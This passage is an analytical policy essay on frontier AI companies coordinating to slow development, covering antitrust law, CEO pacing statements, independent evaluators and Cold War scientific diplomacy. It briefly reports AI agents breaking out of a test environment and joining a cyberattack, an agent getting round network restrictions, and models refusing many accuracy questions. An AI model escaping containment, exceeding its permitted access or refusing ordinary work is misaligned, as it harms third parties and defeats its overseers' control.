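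The Forum has also begun to write common standards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists a paper that sorts the results of biological safety tests by whether a company should publish them, show them only to trusted experts or keep them to itself. Another paper covers when a model's biological abilities may call for more tests or stronger safeguards. Such thresholds give members a shared idea of when to worry, but each company still decides for itself whether its model has crossed one.

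OpenAI and Anthropic came closer to inspecting each other in 2025, when each ran its internal safety tests on the other's models. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help simulated users with plainly harmful requests. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas OpenAI's reasoning models answered more often and made more errors. Each company learned something about its own models that its staff might have overlooked or got used to.

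Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sees a weakness in testing only models that were already public. A flaw found at that stage has already reached customers. INPO's teams, by contrast, go into a working plant and can see what outsiders cannot. A rival has good reason to look hard for faults, but if it wants to repeat the exercise, it also has a reason to describe them gently. Neither company had agreed to do anything if it failed the tests.

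In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory organisation. The idea came from a proposal by Demis Hassabis, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The organisation would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The companies tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hope to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The companies have not said what enforcement powers it would have.

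FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the business. Brokers who deal with the public must generally belong to it by law, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at first wanted federal oversight for their planned AI safety organization too. According to 李's Chinese-language report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, that idea failed because Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be assessed in the first round.

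If the authority starts on those terms, it will resemble early Responsible Care more than INPO or FINRA. It could still be useful, because three companies can monitor one another more easily than well over a hundred chemical makers could, and certified auditors would be a real improvement on self-reporting. A government could also add sanctions later, which would be easier with standards and auditors already in place. Until then, companies can avoid audits by not joining, or leave if they dislike an auditor's findings.

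### What antitrust law allows

Antitrust law is an obstacle for companies that want to restrain one another, though INPO's members hardly had to consider it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Courts judge most such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. They usually rule a few kinds illegal outright, whatever the motive, because these so rarely do any good.

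Felstead lists forms of AI cooperation that could fall into the forbidden group. An agreement to delay models or limit their abilities might count as a restriction of output. If two companies agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, they would be dividing the market. Setting a minimum price for the safest models, even to pay for safety research, would be price fixing. Exchanging sensitive information, such as release dates or pricing plans, is also risky because it can help companies collude without an explicit deal.

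The danger for a joint pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead considers a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett that has four versions. In each, developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and resume once they have adequate precautions.

| How the companies come to pause | Antitrust risk, in Felstead's view |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
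| They sign a contract to pause together | Considerable, because courts may treat it as a limit on output |
| Each contracts with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help |
| A law or regulation requires the pause | None |

Even if two chief executives trust each other, a private agreement between them is about the worst legal basis for a pause, because the agreement itself is the offence under competition law. Their safest course is to argue publicly for a law that binds them both. In its charter, for example, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to building human-level AI, and to start helping it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but Felstead notes that helping would presumably need the rival's consent, which might turn a unilateral act into an unlawful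 agreement.

An agreement between rival companies may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In 1978 the U.S. Supreme Court heard a case about a society of professional engineers that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would be dangerous, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was the problem. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that judges may weigh safety against competition at all.

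Still, the law probably forbids less than companies fear. Felstead thinks that testing one another's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research would mostly be legal under the rule of reason. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. But an investigation is expensive even for a company that wins, so uncertainty alone can deter cooperation.

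AI companies have reason to fear being sued if they coordinate. On 18 September 2026, soon after several AI leaders called for a slowdown, four paying users filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. The users argue that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate (TechSpot, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*).

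AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. As the title of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* indicates, officials suspect the leading companies of trying to keep newcomers out. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The suspicion is hard to dispel, because companies would need permission to compete less whether they planned an honest safety pact or a cartel. But a pact would be of little use to a cartel if it named the dangers that trigger a pause, ended on a fixed date and let outsiders review it.

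Felstead proposes writing such limits into law. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 already guarantees that joint research ventures are judged under the rule of reason, and ventures that notify the government pay only actual damages, rather than triple, if they lose an antitrust suit. But the act excludes agreements to restrict output. Felstead would add a narrow exception for pauses that respond to specific dangers through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. To allow information sharing, he favours copying a 2015 law that lets companies share warnings about cyberattacks without antitrust liability. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, has drafted a similar bill for the risks of frontier AI.

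Congress may pass neither, so Felstead also looks at what the antitrust agencies could do alone. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on when competitors could work together with little antitrust risk. The old safe zones covered ventures whose members held no more than a fifth of the market, and research ventures with at least three independent rivals. A pact among all the leading AI companies would probably fail both tests, because it is meant to include every serious rival. New guidelines would therefore need a separate safe harbour for safety work.

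The quickest remedy is a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. Most of the antitrust experts whom the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted in November 2026 opposed a special exemption, but many welcomed such guidance. One warned that industries have often passed off anticompetitive standards as safety measures. A letter would help with modest projects such as shared testing, but it covers only the department's current intentions, and private parties bring most U.S. antitrust cases. A favourable letter would not have stopped the four subscribers from suing.

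## Did agreement among AI staff and chief executives in 2026 slow the companies?

Between July and November 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies, and then several chief executives, said publicly that AI might need to advance more slowly. If agreement between people changes what their organisations do, these statements should have affected when those companies trained and released their models.

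The staff acted first, in July, when 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement warning that automated AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. They did not ask their employers to slow down.

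Dario Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist. So this was not simply a case of staff pressure later persuading the leadership.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helps establish common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everybody knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. Before July, a researcher at OpenAI who wanted the option of a slowdown might have assumed that her counterparts at Google would oppose it. Afterwards, they could see each other's names on the statement. In an assurance game, learning that others agree can be enough to change what people do, but only if the people who learn it also control the choice.

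### Nine hours in September

OpenAI had already paused training once before the chief executives spoke up. In July, thousands of its AI agents broke out of a closed test environment, and hundreds took part in a cyberattack on another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had also moved resources towards safety.

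On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed that many researchers at the two companies think AI could kill everyone. He put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%. The same week, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with its rivals, though he was not sure they would all agree.

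On 11 September, *Fortune*'s editor asked Altman, much as Grace had, why he didn't get into a room with Amodei, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis and come up with a plan. Altman replied, "I think that will happen," and added that he would not announce private discussions in advance (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*).

The next day, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. Within nine hours, Musk, Altman and Hassabis had also endorsed slower development, according to Axios's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres.

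In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI's growing ability to help build its successors had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and in the attack on Hugging Face, a swarm of agents had gone after targets that nobody had given them. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra year or two to study today's models could greatly reduce the risk.

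His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators employee-like access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where antitrust law gets in the way. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

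ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes different levels of the third step. The most feasible is a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one is an agreement to test models before release, possibly through a global standards body. The hardest is a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei argues that a country gives up little strategic advantage by slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress. He compares this to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side able to deter the other.

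### A pledge, a debate and two more essays

Mark Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). But by the end of September he had joined Amodei and Musk in signing a White House document called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The other signatories were Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and President Trump.

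Zuckerberg could probably sign because the document committed companies to much less than Amodei had asked for. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes its principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous capabilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that its controls work. The chief executives had called for a common slowdown less than three weeks before they signed.

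In October, Altman described to OpenAI's employees three proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that the company would soon find pacing hard, and that getting every frontier developer to agree on a method would be harder still.

The disagreement was plain in essays that Anthropic's and OpenAI's leaders published on 30 November. Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Under pacing, the government would block a model that reached certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

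A speed limit on how fast models improve is a different rule from a ceiling on how capable they become. A company that improved its models slowly for many years could obey the speed limit and still exceed the ceiling, while one that raced to a point just below the ceiling would break only the speed limit. Each company could therefore accuse the other of recklessness while keeping to its own rule.

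### What the companies did

Anthropic kept its promise about evaluators within five weeks. On 15 October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic was also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. METR sent six people, who received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's published conclusions but can make it remove some sensitive information.

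On 5 November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could give its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

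Pacing is hard to verify. A rival that wants to know whether Anthropic is slowing down needs evidence of how quickly its research is moving and why, and the rival could use that evidence to move faster. An evaluator working inside both companies could see each company's secrets and tell the other only whether that company was keeping to an agreed pace. Two friends at the companies could not do this without breaching their employers' confidentiality.

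The companies also held up training on three occasions.

| Company | What it did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused training for two weeks from late July | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most advanced models in September | An agent under test had got round its network restrictions |
| Anthropic | Delayed its next model's pretraining from November to January | It wanted a higher standard of safety |

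OpenAI's second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when an agent that was not supposed to have internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the stronger defences with which the company was resuming.

Anthropic's delay is the more interesting one because Amodei says no incident prompted it. The company put off pretraining, the first stage of building a model, by at least six weeks so that it could improve the model's alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and protect the model from theft. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude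 model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), and kept its existing models on sale.

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By those figures, Anthropic risked nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only 12% to 23% of a lead of 6 to 12 months over Chinese companies.

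Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait, described in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait two weeks before using it in research meant to improve later models. This does little at present. If each model took twelve weeks to build and then immediately helped build the next, the wait would lengthen the cycle by 17%. If AI cut the building time to two weeks, the same wait would double the cycle, and even if building took no time, the company could complete only about 26 cycles a year. The rule therefore has its largest effect in the runaway case that worries Amodei most. But researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller than these estimates.

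Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the six-week delay was a sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a reader called Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another reader, Jacob Young, answered that someone inside would probably expose such a public deception. That is a fair point about an outright lie, but a weaker one about a delay that required little sacrifice. METR's six evaluators may be the only people outside Anthropic able to find out.

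### Progress continued to speed up

Anthropic and OpenAI both released stronger models while their leaders called for slower progress. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. It scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The previous best was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The research group Epoch AI reported the new record in *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, and found a few days later that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it.

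Epoch AI had calculated in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. GPT-6 Astra had come out only two or three months before Fable 5.2, so the best score was rising faster than its earlier trend.

METR's results are consistent with this. Ortutay reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the research. Later in November, METR found that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, a six-week delay postpones a gain of about 30% in task length.

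The delay looks small compared with the acceleration. A company that works at double speed for 46 weeks and pauses for six does as much work in that year as it used to do in 92 weeks. To return to its old yearly output by pausing alone, it would have to stop for half the year.

The September agreement may still have had an effect. Companies had probably done much of the work on their November models before September, and a delay to pretraining in November can affect only models that come out in 2027. Progress might also have been faster without the delays. But the releases show that although both companies supported pacing, neither held back its best finished model while the other caught up.

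OpenAI said in September that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering. Eleven days later it announced the delay, and its shares rose 15.9% in a day. Shareholders can punish a company that slows down alone, but Anthropic's evidently did not. A single day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, though, and the shareholders may have been reacting to something else.

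### Cartel and capture

Some critics read the calls for pacing as an attempt by the leaders to protect their position. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya wrote on the day of Amodei's first essay that it argued for stopping open-source AI and concentrating power in Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller companies had already complained about a voluntary federal framework that came out of a White House meeting with the largest ones in August. They have reason to worry, because if testing and auditing cost $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $500 million would spend 10%.

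Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he objects that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way. Karpf argues that Amodei wants the government to require testing that Anthropic already does, and that he was not worried enough to delay the stock listing. Karpf would rather have regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission hold companies liable for the harm they do.

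Amodei's second essay partly answers the concern about regulatory capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that a federal law should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that mainly wanted to capture its regulator would more likely ask for a national rule that replaced state laws and for protection from lawsuits. Still, a rule can help both the public and the market leader, so Amodei's sincerity does not settle whether his rules are the right ones.

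The suspicion of a cartel is slightly different because it concerns customers as well as competitors. If all the leading companies delay their next models together, each can sell its current models for longer before they become obsolete, and spend less on training in the meantime. A less flattering possible explanation for the rise in Anthropic's shares is that investors expected the whole industry to compete less. But Anthropic delayed on its own, without any announced promise from OpenAI to do the same, and a company that slows down alone gives its rivals a chance to take its customers.

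Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose severe fines. He also asks who will pay the evaluators, and argues that if they sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, which failed to expose the energy company's fraud.

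In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) adds that METR has too few staff and only as much authority as Anthropic chooses to give it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Friendships help rival researchers cooperate, but they create a conflict of interest when one friend has to inspect the other. Gyges argues that an accountant with such close ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

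METR does have some independence. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't have to rely on fees from the companies it inspects. In November it concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was accelerating the company's research. These are good signs about METR's character, but they don't answer the objection about authority, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but nobody has given it the power to stop a training run.

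### Is a shared position worth anything by itself?

David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, thinks companies that want to slow down should do so without waiting for the government. Altman partly agreed, saying in September that OpenAI did not need a new law or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

The usual argument against slowing down alone is that it hands the lead to a less careful company. RogerDearnaley defended Anthropic this way in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. Suppose Anthropic's leaders think AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if they build it quickly and a 60% chance if a rival does. By their estimate, stopping alone would lower the chance by 20 percentage points. But the rival's leaders may make the same estimates in favor of their own company, in which case both companies continue and each regards itself as the responsible one.

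Mowshowitz raises a related objection to Amodei's "race to the top", which spreads good practice but also speeds up the whole field. He thinks even the best current safety practice is badly inadequate, so spreading it does little to make up for the added speed.

Others think it valuable that so many rivals now say the same thing. Jacob Young considered Amodei's statement worth celebrating for its candour alone. Schulman's point about common knowledge supports him, but an endorsement that requires no sacrifice gives a rival little evidence of what a company will do. Suppose Anthropic thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI is willing to slow down if others do. The table gives invented figures for how likely a willing company and an unwilling one would be to take each step. It also shows how likely Anthropic should think it is that OpenAI is willing after seeing it take that step.

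| What OpenAI does | Likelihood if willing | Likelihood if unwilling | Chance that it is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses pacing in public | 90% | 70% | 56% |
| Announces a delay that nobody can check | 40% | 30% | 57% |
| Delays, and trusted evaluators confirm that it was costly | 40% | 10% | 80% |

In the assurance game described earlier, a party cooperates only if it is more than 67% sure that the other will. If Anthropic starts from even odds, seeing another company take a step makes it sure enough only if companies willing to cooperate are more than twice as likely as unwilling ones to take that step. Praising somebody else's essay does not meet that standard, because a company that intends to race can praise it too, and an unverified delay is barely stronger evidence.

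The September endorsements probably had some value as a start. They made it less embarrassing for a company to slow down and gave critics a promise to hold the leaders to. The evaluators matter more because they can provide evidence of later delays that a rival might believe.

### What else could explain the delays

The order of events suggests that the September agreement had little to do with OpenAI's restraint. The company first paused in July, before any chief executive had endorsed Amodei's essay. Its second pause came after the endorsements, but an agent had escaped again and OpenAI needed to find the gap, which would have been a reason to stop even for a company with no friends in the industry.

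OpenAI was also short of computing power. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for GPT-6 Astra led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September. A pause in training can free chips for paying customers, so it can be a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

Every company had a political motive, because companies that expect new rules benefit from looking responsible beforehand and proposing rules they can live with. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) recounts that in the first week of June, the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI, two members of Congress were circulating a draft federal bill, and OpenAI published its own blueprint for a law. By September, Berkowitz described a surge of public and congressional outrage. A new Congress takes office in January,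 amid growing calls for restrictions on AI. One commenter on Anthropic's delay noted that it would end at about the time the new members took their seats.

Anthropic's delay is harder to explain in these ways, so it is the best candidate for an effect of the shared position. Berkowitz notes that the company had gone back and forth on the value of slowing down alone, and this time it slowed down without having had an incident of its own. But OpenAI had by then lost several weeks to its two pauses, so Anthropic could give up six weeks with less risk to its lead. RogerDearnaley suggests that Chinese companies were also falling behind, because American companies had made it harder to train new models on their models' output. If so, Anthropic's incentives had changed, and Amodei could have accepted the delay without trusting Altman any more than before.

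Private talks may have mattered too. Altman mentioned some in September, and the two companies' leaders published essays on the same day in November. But both companies had been writing about pacing for months, and Altman and Brockman's essay came out after Amodei's, so they may just have been responding to it.

Better evidence would come from how a company acts when its agreement with rivals conflicts with its interests. Suppose Google, with no incident of its own, finished a model that would have taken the lead, held it back because OpenAI had promised to do the same, and released it once OpenAI broke that promise. Fear of regulation would not easily explain that. A comparison with Meta would also help, because Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown while facing the same Congress and much the same public. If Meta slows down as much as the others, politics is the more likely cause. If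 it doesn't, agreement among the other leaders may have mattered, though they may also have been more worried to begin with.

The executives' messages to one another would be more direct evidence, and the subscribers' lawsuit over the slowdown could make some of them public. If they show that one chief executive delayed a training run because another had given his word, they would support the hope that personal agreement can change what companies do. They would also support the subscribers' claim that the companies coordinated unlawfully.

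The two companies have begun to do some of this work together. Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026) reported on 8 December that Anthropic and OpenAI are sharing data on how fast their models are improving, but disagree about how to measure that improvement and when to slow down. Their situation is roughly that of Barrett and Dannenberg's students when nobody knew the target, except that the companies can still set one. Before they do, Anthropic must decide in January whether its next model is safe enough to start training.

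## How have scientists' ties across borders changed what governments do?

Any limit that Anthropic and OpenAI agree on would bind only the two of them. The US government could extend it to every American company and negotiate with other governments about companies elsewhere, but officials who have never trained a model would first have to decide what to negotiate for. Officials usually turn to experts for advice, and experts in different countries often know one another. Since 1939, scientists have repeatedly used their access to officials and their ties to foreign colleagues to try to change what states do about dangerous technologies, with very mixed results.

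### From expertise to policy

The political scientist Peter Haas called such networks "epistemic communities". His *Introduction* to a journal's special issue on the subject (Haas, 1992) defines one as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence about it, and a preferred kind of policy. AI researchers as a whole do not fit this definition, because they disagree about whether advanced AI is dangerous, but a group of them who believe it is and agree on a remedy could.

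Haas argues that these experts begin to influence state policy when governments are uncertain. A government faces a problem whose outcome depends on what other states do, or whose consequences it cannot estimate. Guessing a rival's intentions is not enough, so it asks specialists how the physical or social process works. The specialists may tell leaders what their country's interests are, or point out facts from which leaders can work them out. Those leaders then try to persuade other governments, which may be getting the same advice from their own members of the network. Finally, some of the experts take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view becomes routine and can outlast the conditions that first made it welcome.

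The ozone layer is one of Haas's examples. Ministers in the 1980s could not see for themselves that refrigerants and spray cans were thinning it, so chemists had to explain the danger before any government could have an interest in preventing it.

Haas concludes that networks influence the form of particular policies, but that the distribution of power between states strongly affects how far governments follow the networks' advice. In the special issue, John Ikenberry found that British and American economists could shape the settlement after the Second World War only in areas away from the main political fights. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, points out that most later research looked at groups of scientists, one case at a time. This biases the evidence, because scholars who choose a single case are likely to choose one where the scientists seem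 to have succeeded.

### Pugwash and the test ban

Gardels recalls in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* that in 1955 Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called on scientists from East and West to meet as human beings instead of as citizens of rival states. About two dozen did so in July 1957 at Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia that gave its name to a long series of conferences. Participants came as individuals, talked in private and told officials at home what they had heard. This kind of unofficial diplomacy, in which people discuss matters of state without formally representing their governments, is often called Track II.

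Their first major subject was a ban on nuclear tests, which would be hard to enforce if a country could test underground and pass off the tremor as an earthquake. In 1958 an official conference of Eastern and Western experts agreed that about 180 monitoring posts would catch most cheating. New American measurements soon suggested that this was too optimistic, and the negotiations stalled.

In January 1960 Joseph Rotblat, the physicist who ran Pugwash, proposed a meeting in Geneva to help settle the technical disagreements. *The paradox of state strength* (Evangelista, 1995) cites letters from the Soviet archives showing that the president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had to ask the Communist Party's Central Committee for permission to send a delegation, and that the party's Secretariat took up the request a month later.

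At a private Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, Soviet and American scientists jointly proposed sealed, automatic seismometers that would record tremors on Soviet soil without foreign staff. That December, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea and offered President Kennedy three such stations, along with two or three inspections a year.

The same informal contacts also did some harm. Khrushchev had gathered from conversations between American and Soviet officials and scientists that Washington would accept two to four inspections. The American government then asked for at least seven, and Khrushchev complained that this made him look foolish in front of the colleagues he had persuaded to support the offer. People speaking unofficially can suggest ideas that diplomats could not risk raising, but their listeners may mistake those suggestions for promises.

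The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 left out underground tests, and so avoided the problem the scientists had worked hardest on. It banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The scientists had helped to keep the negotiations going and had clarified which tests could be detected from outside a country. But public anger over radioactive fallout and fear after the Cuban missile crisis also pushed both leaders towards a deal. Neither gave up much, because the United States and the Soviet Union could still test underground, where they carried out roughly three-quarters of all their nuclear tests.

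### Learning to fear a defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 is a better test of Haas's theory, because Soviet leaders first had to change their minds about their country's interest. As late as 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, publicly defended anti-missile systems, and his country was building one around Moscow.

American strategists had come to the opposite view by simple reasoning. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack only if 100 of its warheads would get through in retaliation. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 200. If the country thinks the defence could stop anywhere from a quarter to three-quarters, a cautious planner will prepare for the worst and build 400. If the defence then stops only a quarter, 300 warheads would get through, three times as many as before the rival built it. The rival, seeing 400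 warheads, has a reason to build more warheads and defences of its own.

Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, credits an American epistemic community with creating the shared understanding on which nuclear arms control rests. Nobody had fought a nuclear war, so leaders' expectations of one came from theories and models, which this group supplied. Several of its members joined the U.S. government, so the experts did not have to persuade it from outside. Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, reports that a Harvard–MIT seminar on arms control around 1960 included Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger, McGeorge Bundy and Jerome Wiesner. Within a year or so Bundy was Kennedy's national security adviser and Wiesner his science adviser.

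Persuading the Soviet side took longer. American scientists argued their case at Pugwash and in a smaller offshoot, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study group, where the same people met repeatedly. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019) notes that the Soviet participants did not at first accept the logic of mutual deterrence, and that the Americans worked hard to convince them that limiting defences would preserve deterrence. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty that allowed each country only two defended sites.

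Other causes can explain much of this. The Moscow system was expensive and could not have stopped a large attack, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear that an American one would be better. In the United States, an attempt to block missile defence had failed in the Senate by a single vote in 1969, so the government was giving up something it might not have been able to keep. But these were reasons to want a limit only if leaders already understood that a rival's response could cancel out a missile defence. The treaty also partly supports Haas's claim about persistence. It outlived the Soviet Union by ten years, but the United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted a missile defence after all.

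The most direct evidence for Pugwash's influence is a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, who led the Soviet group. He credited Pugwash proposals with a part in six agreements: the test ban, the ABM treaty, the first agreement limiting strategic missiles, and treaties on the spread of nuclear weapons, on seabed weapons and on biological weapons. His own government was about to break the biological weapons treaty on a huge scale. He valued the meetings because they brought together people "who can unofficially inform those government bodies which deal with these problems". But he wrote the report to justify continued state support, as Evangelista and Clavarino's forum points out, so he would probably have claimed success even if Pugwash had achieved little. The Soviet archives held less on these questions than one might hope, according to notes of a 1994 interview in Russian Peace and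 Democracy's *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*.

Governments also intervened in the scientists' work. The Chinese government controlled its Pugwash delegation to pursue state interests. In the early 1960s, the State Department forbade some American scientists who advised it on disarmament to pursue separate talks with Soviet colleagues. American participants sometimes deliberately kept close to the White House because Soviet colleagues took them more seriously if the president seemed to listen to them. Evangelista and colleagues also report that Japanese scientists in the movement wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, while the Americans and Russians took deterrence for granted. The ideas that became treaties were the ones that let both superpowers keep their arsenals.

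### Easy to reach or easy to steer

In *The paradox of state strength*, Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist at Cornell, concludes that a transnational community of disarmament supporters had considerable success in influencing Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defence in the 1980s. This is surprising because the state could limit foreign scientists' influence by deciding who could travel, publish or meet a visitor. After the Soviet system opened up in 1989, the community's members could promote their ideas more freely but had more difficulty getting them adopted.

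In a closed state, few people can reach decision-makers, but a leader who is persuaded can usually get the decision carried out. In an open state, almost anyone, including weapons designers, generals and rival experts, can reach a legislator or a newspaper. Evangelista adds that Soviet leaders gave scientists privileged access because they respected them, whereas American scientists had to compete with other groups for attention. The table uses invented figures to multiply the chance of reaching decision-makers by the chance that their decision survives opposition.

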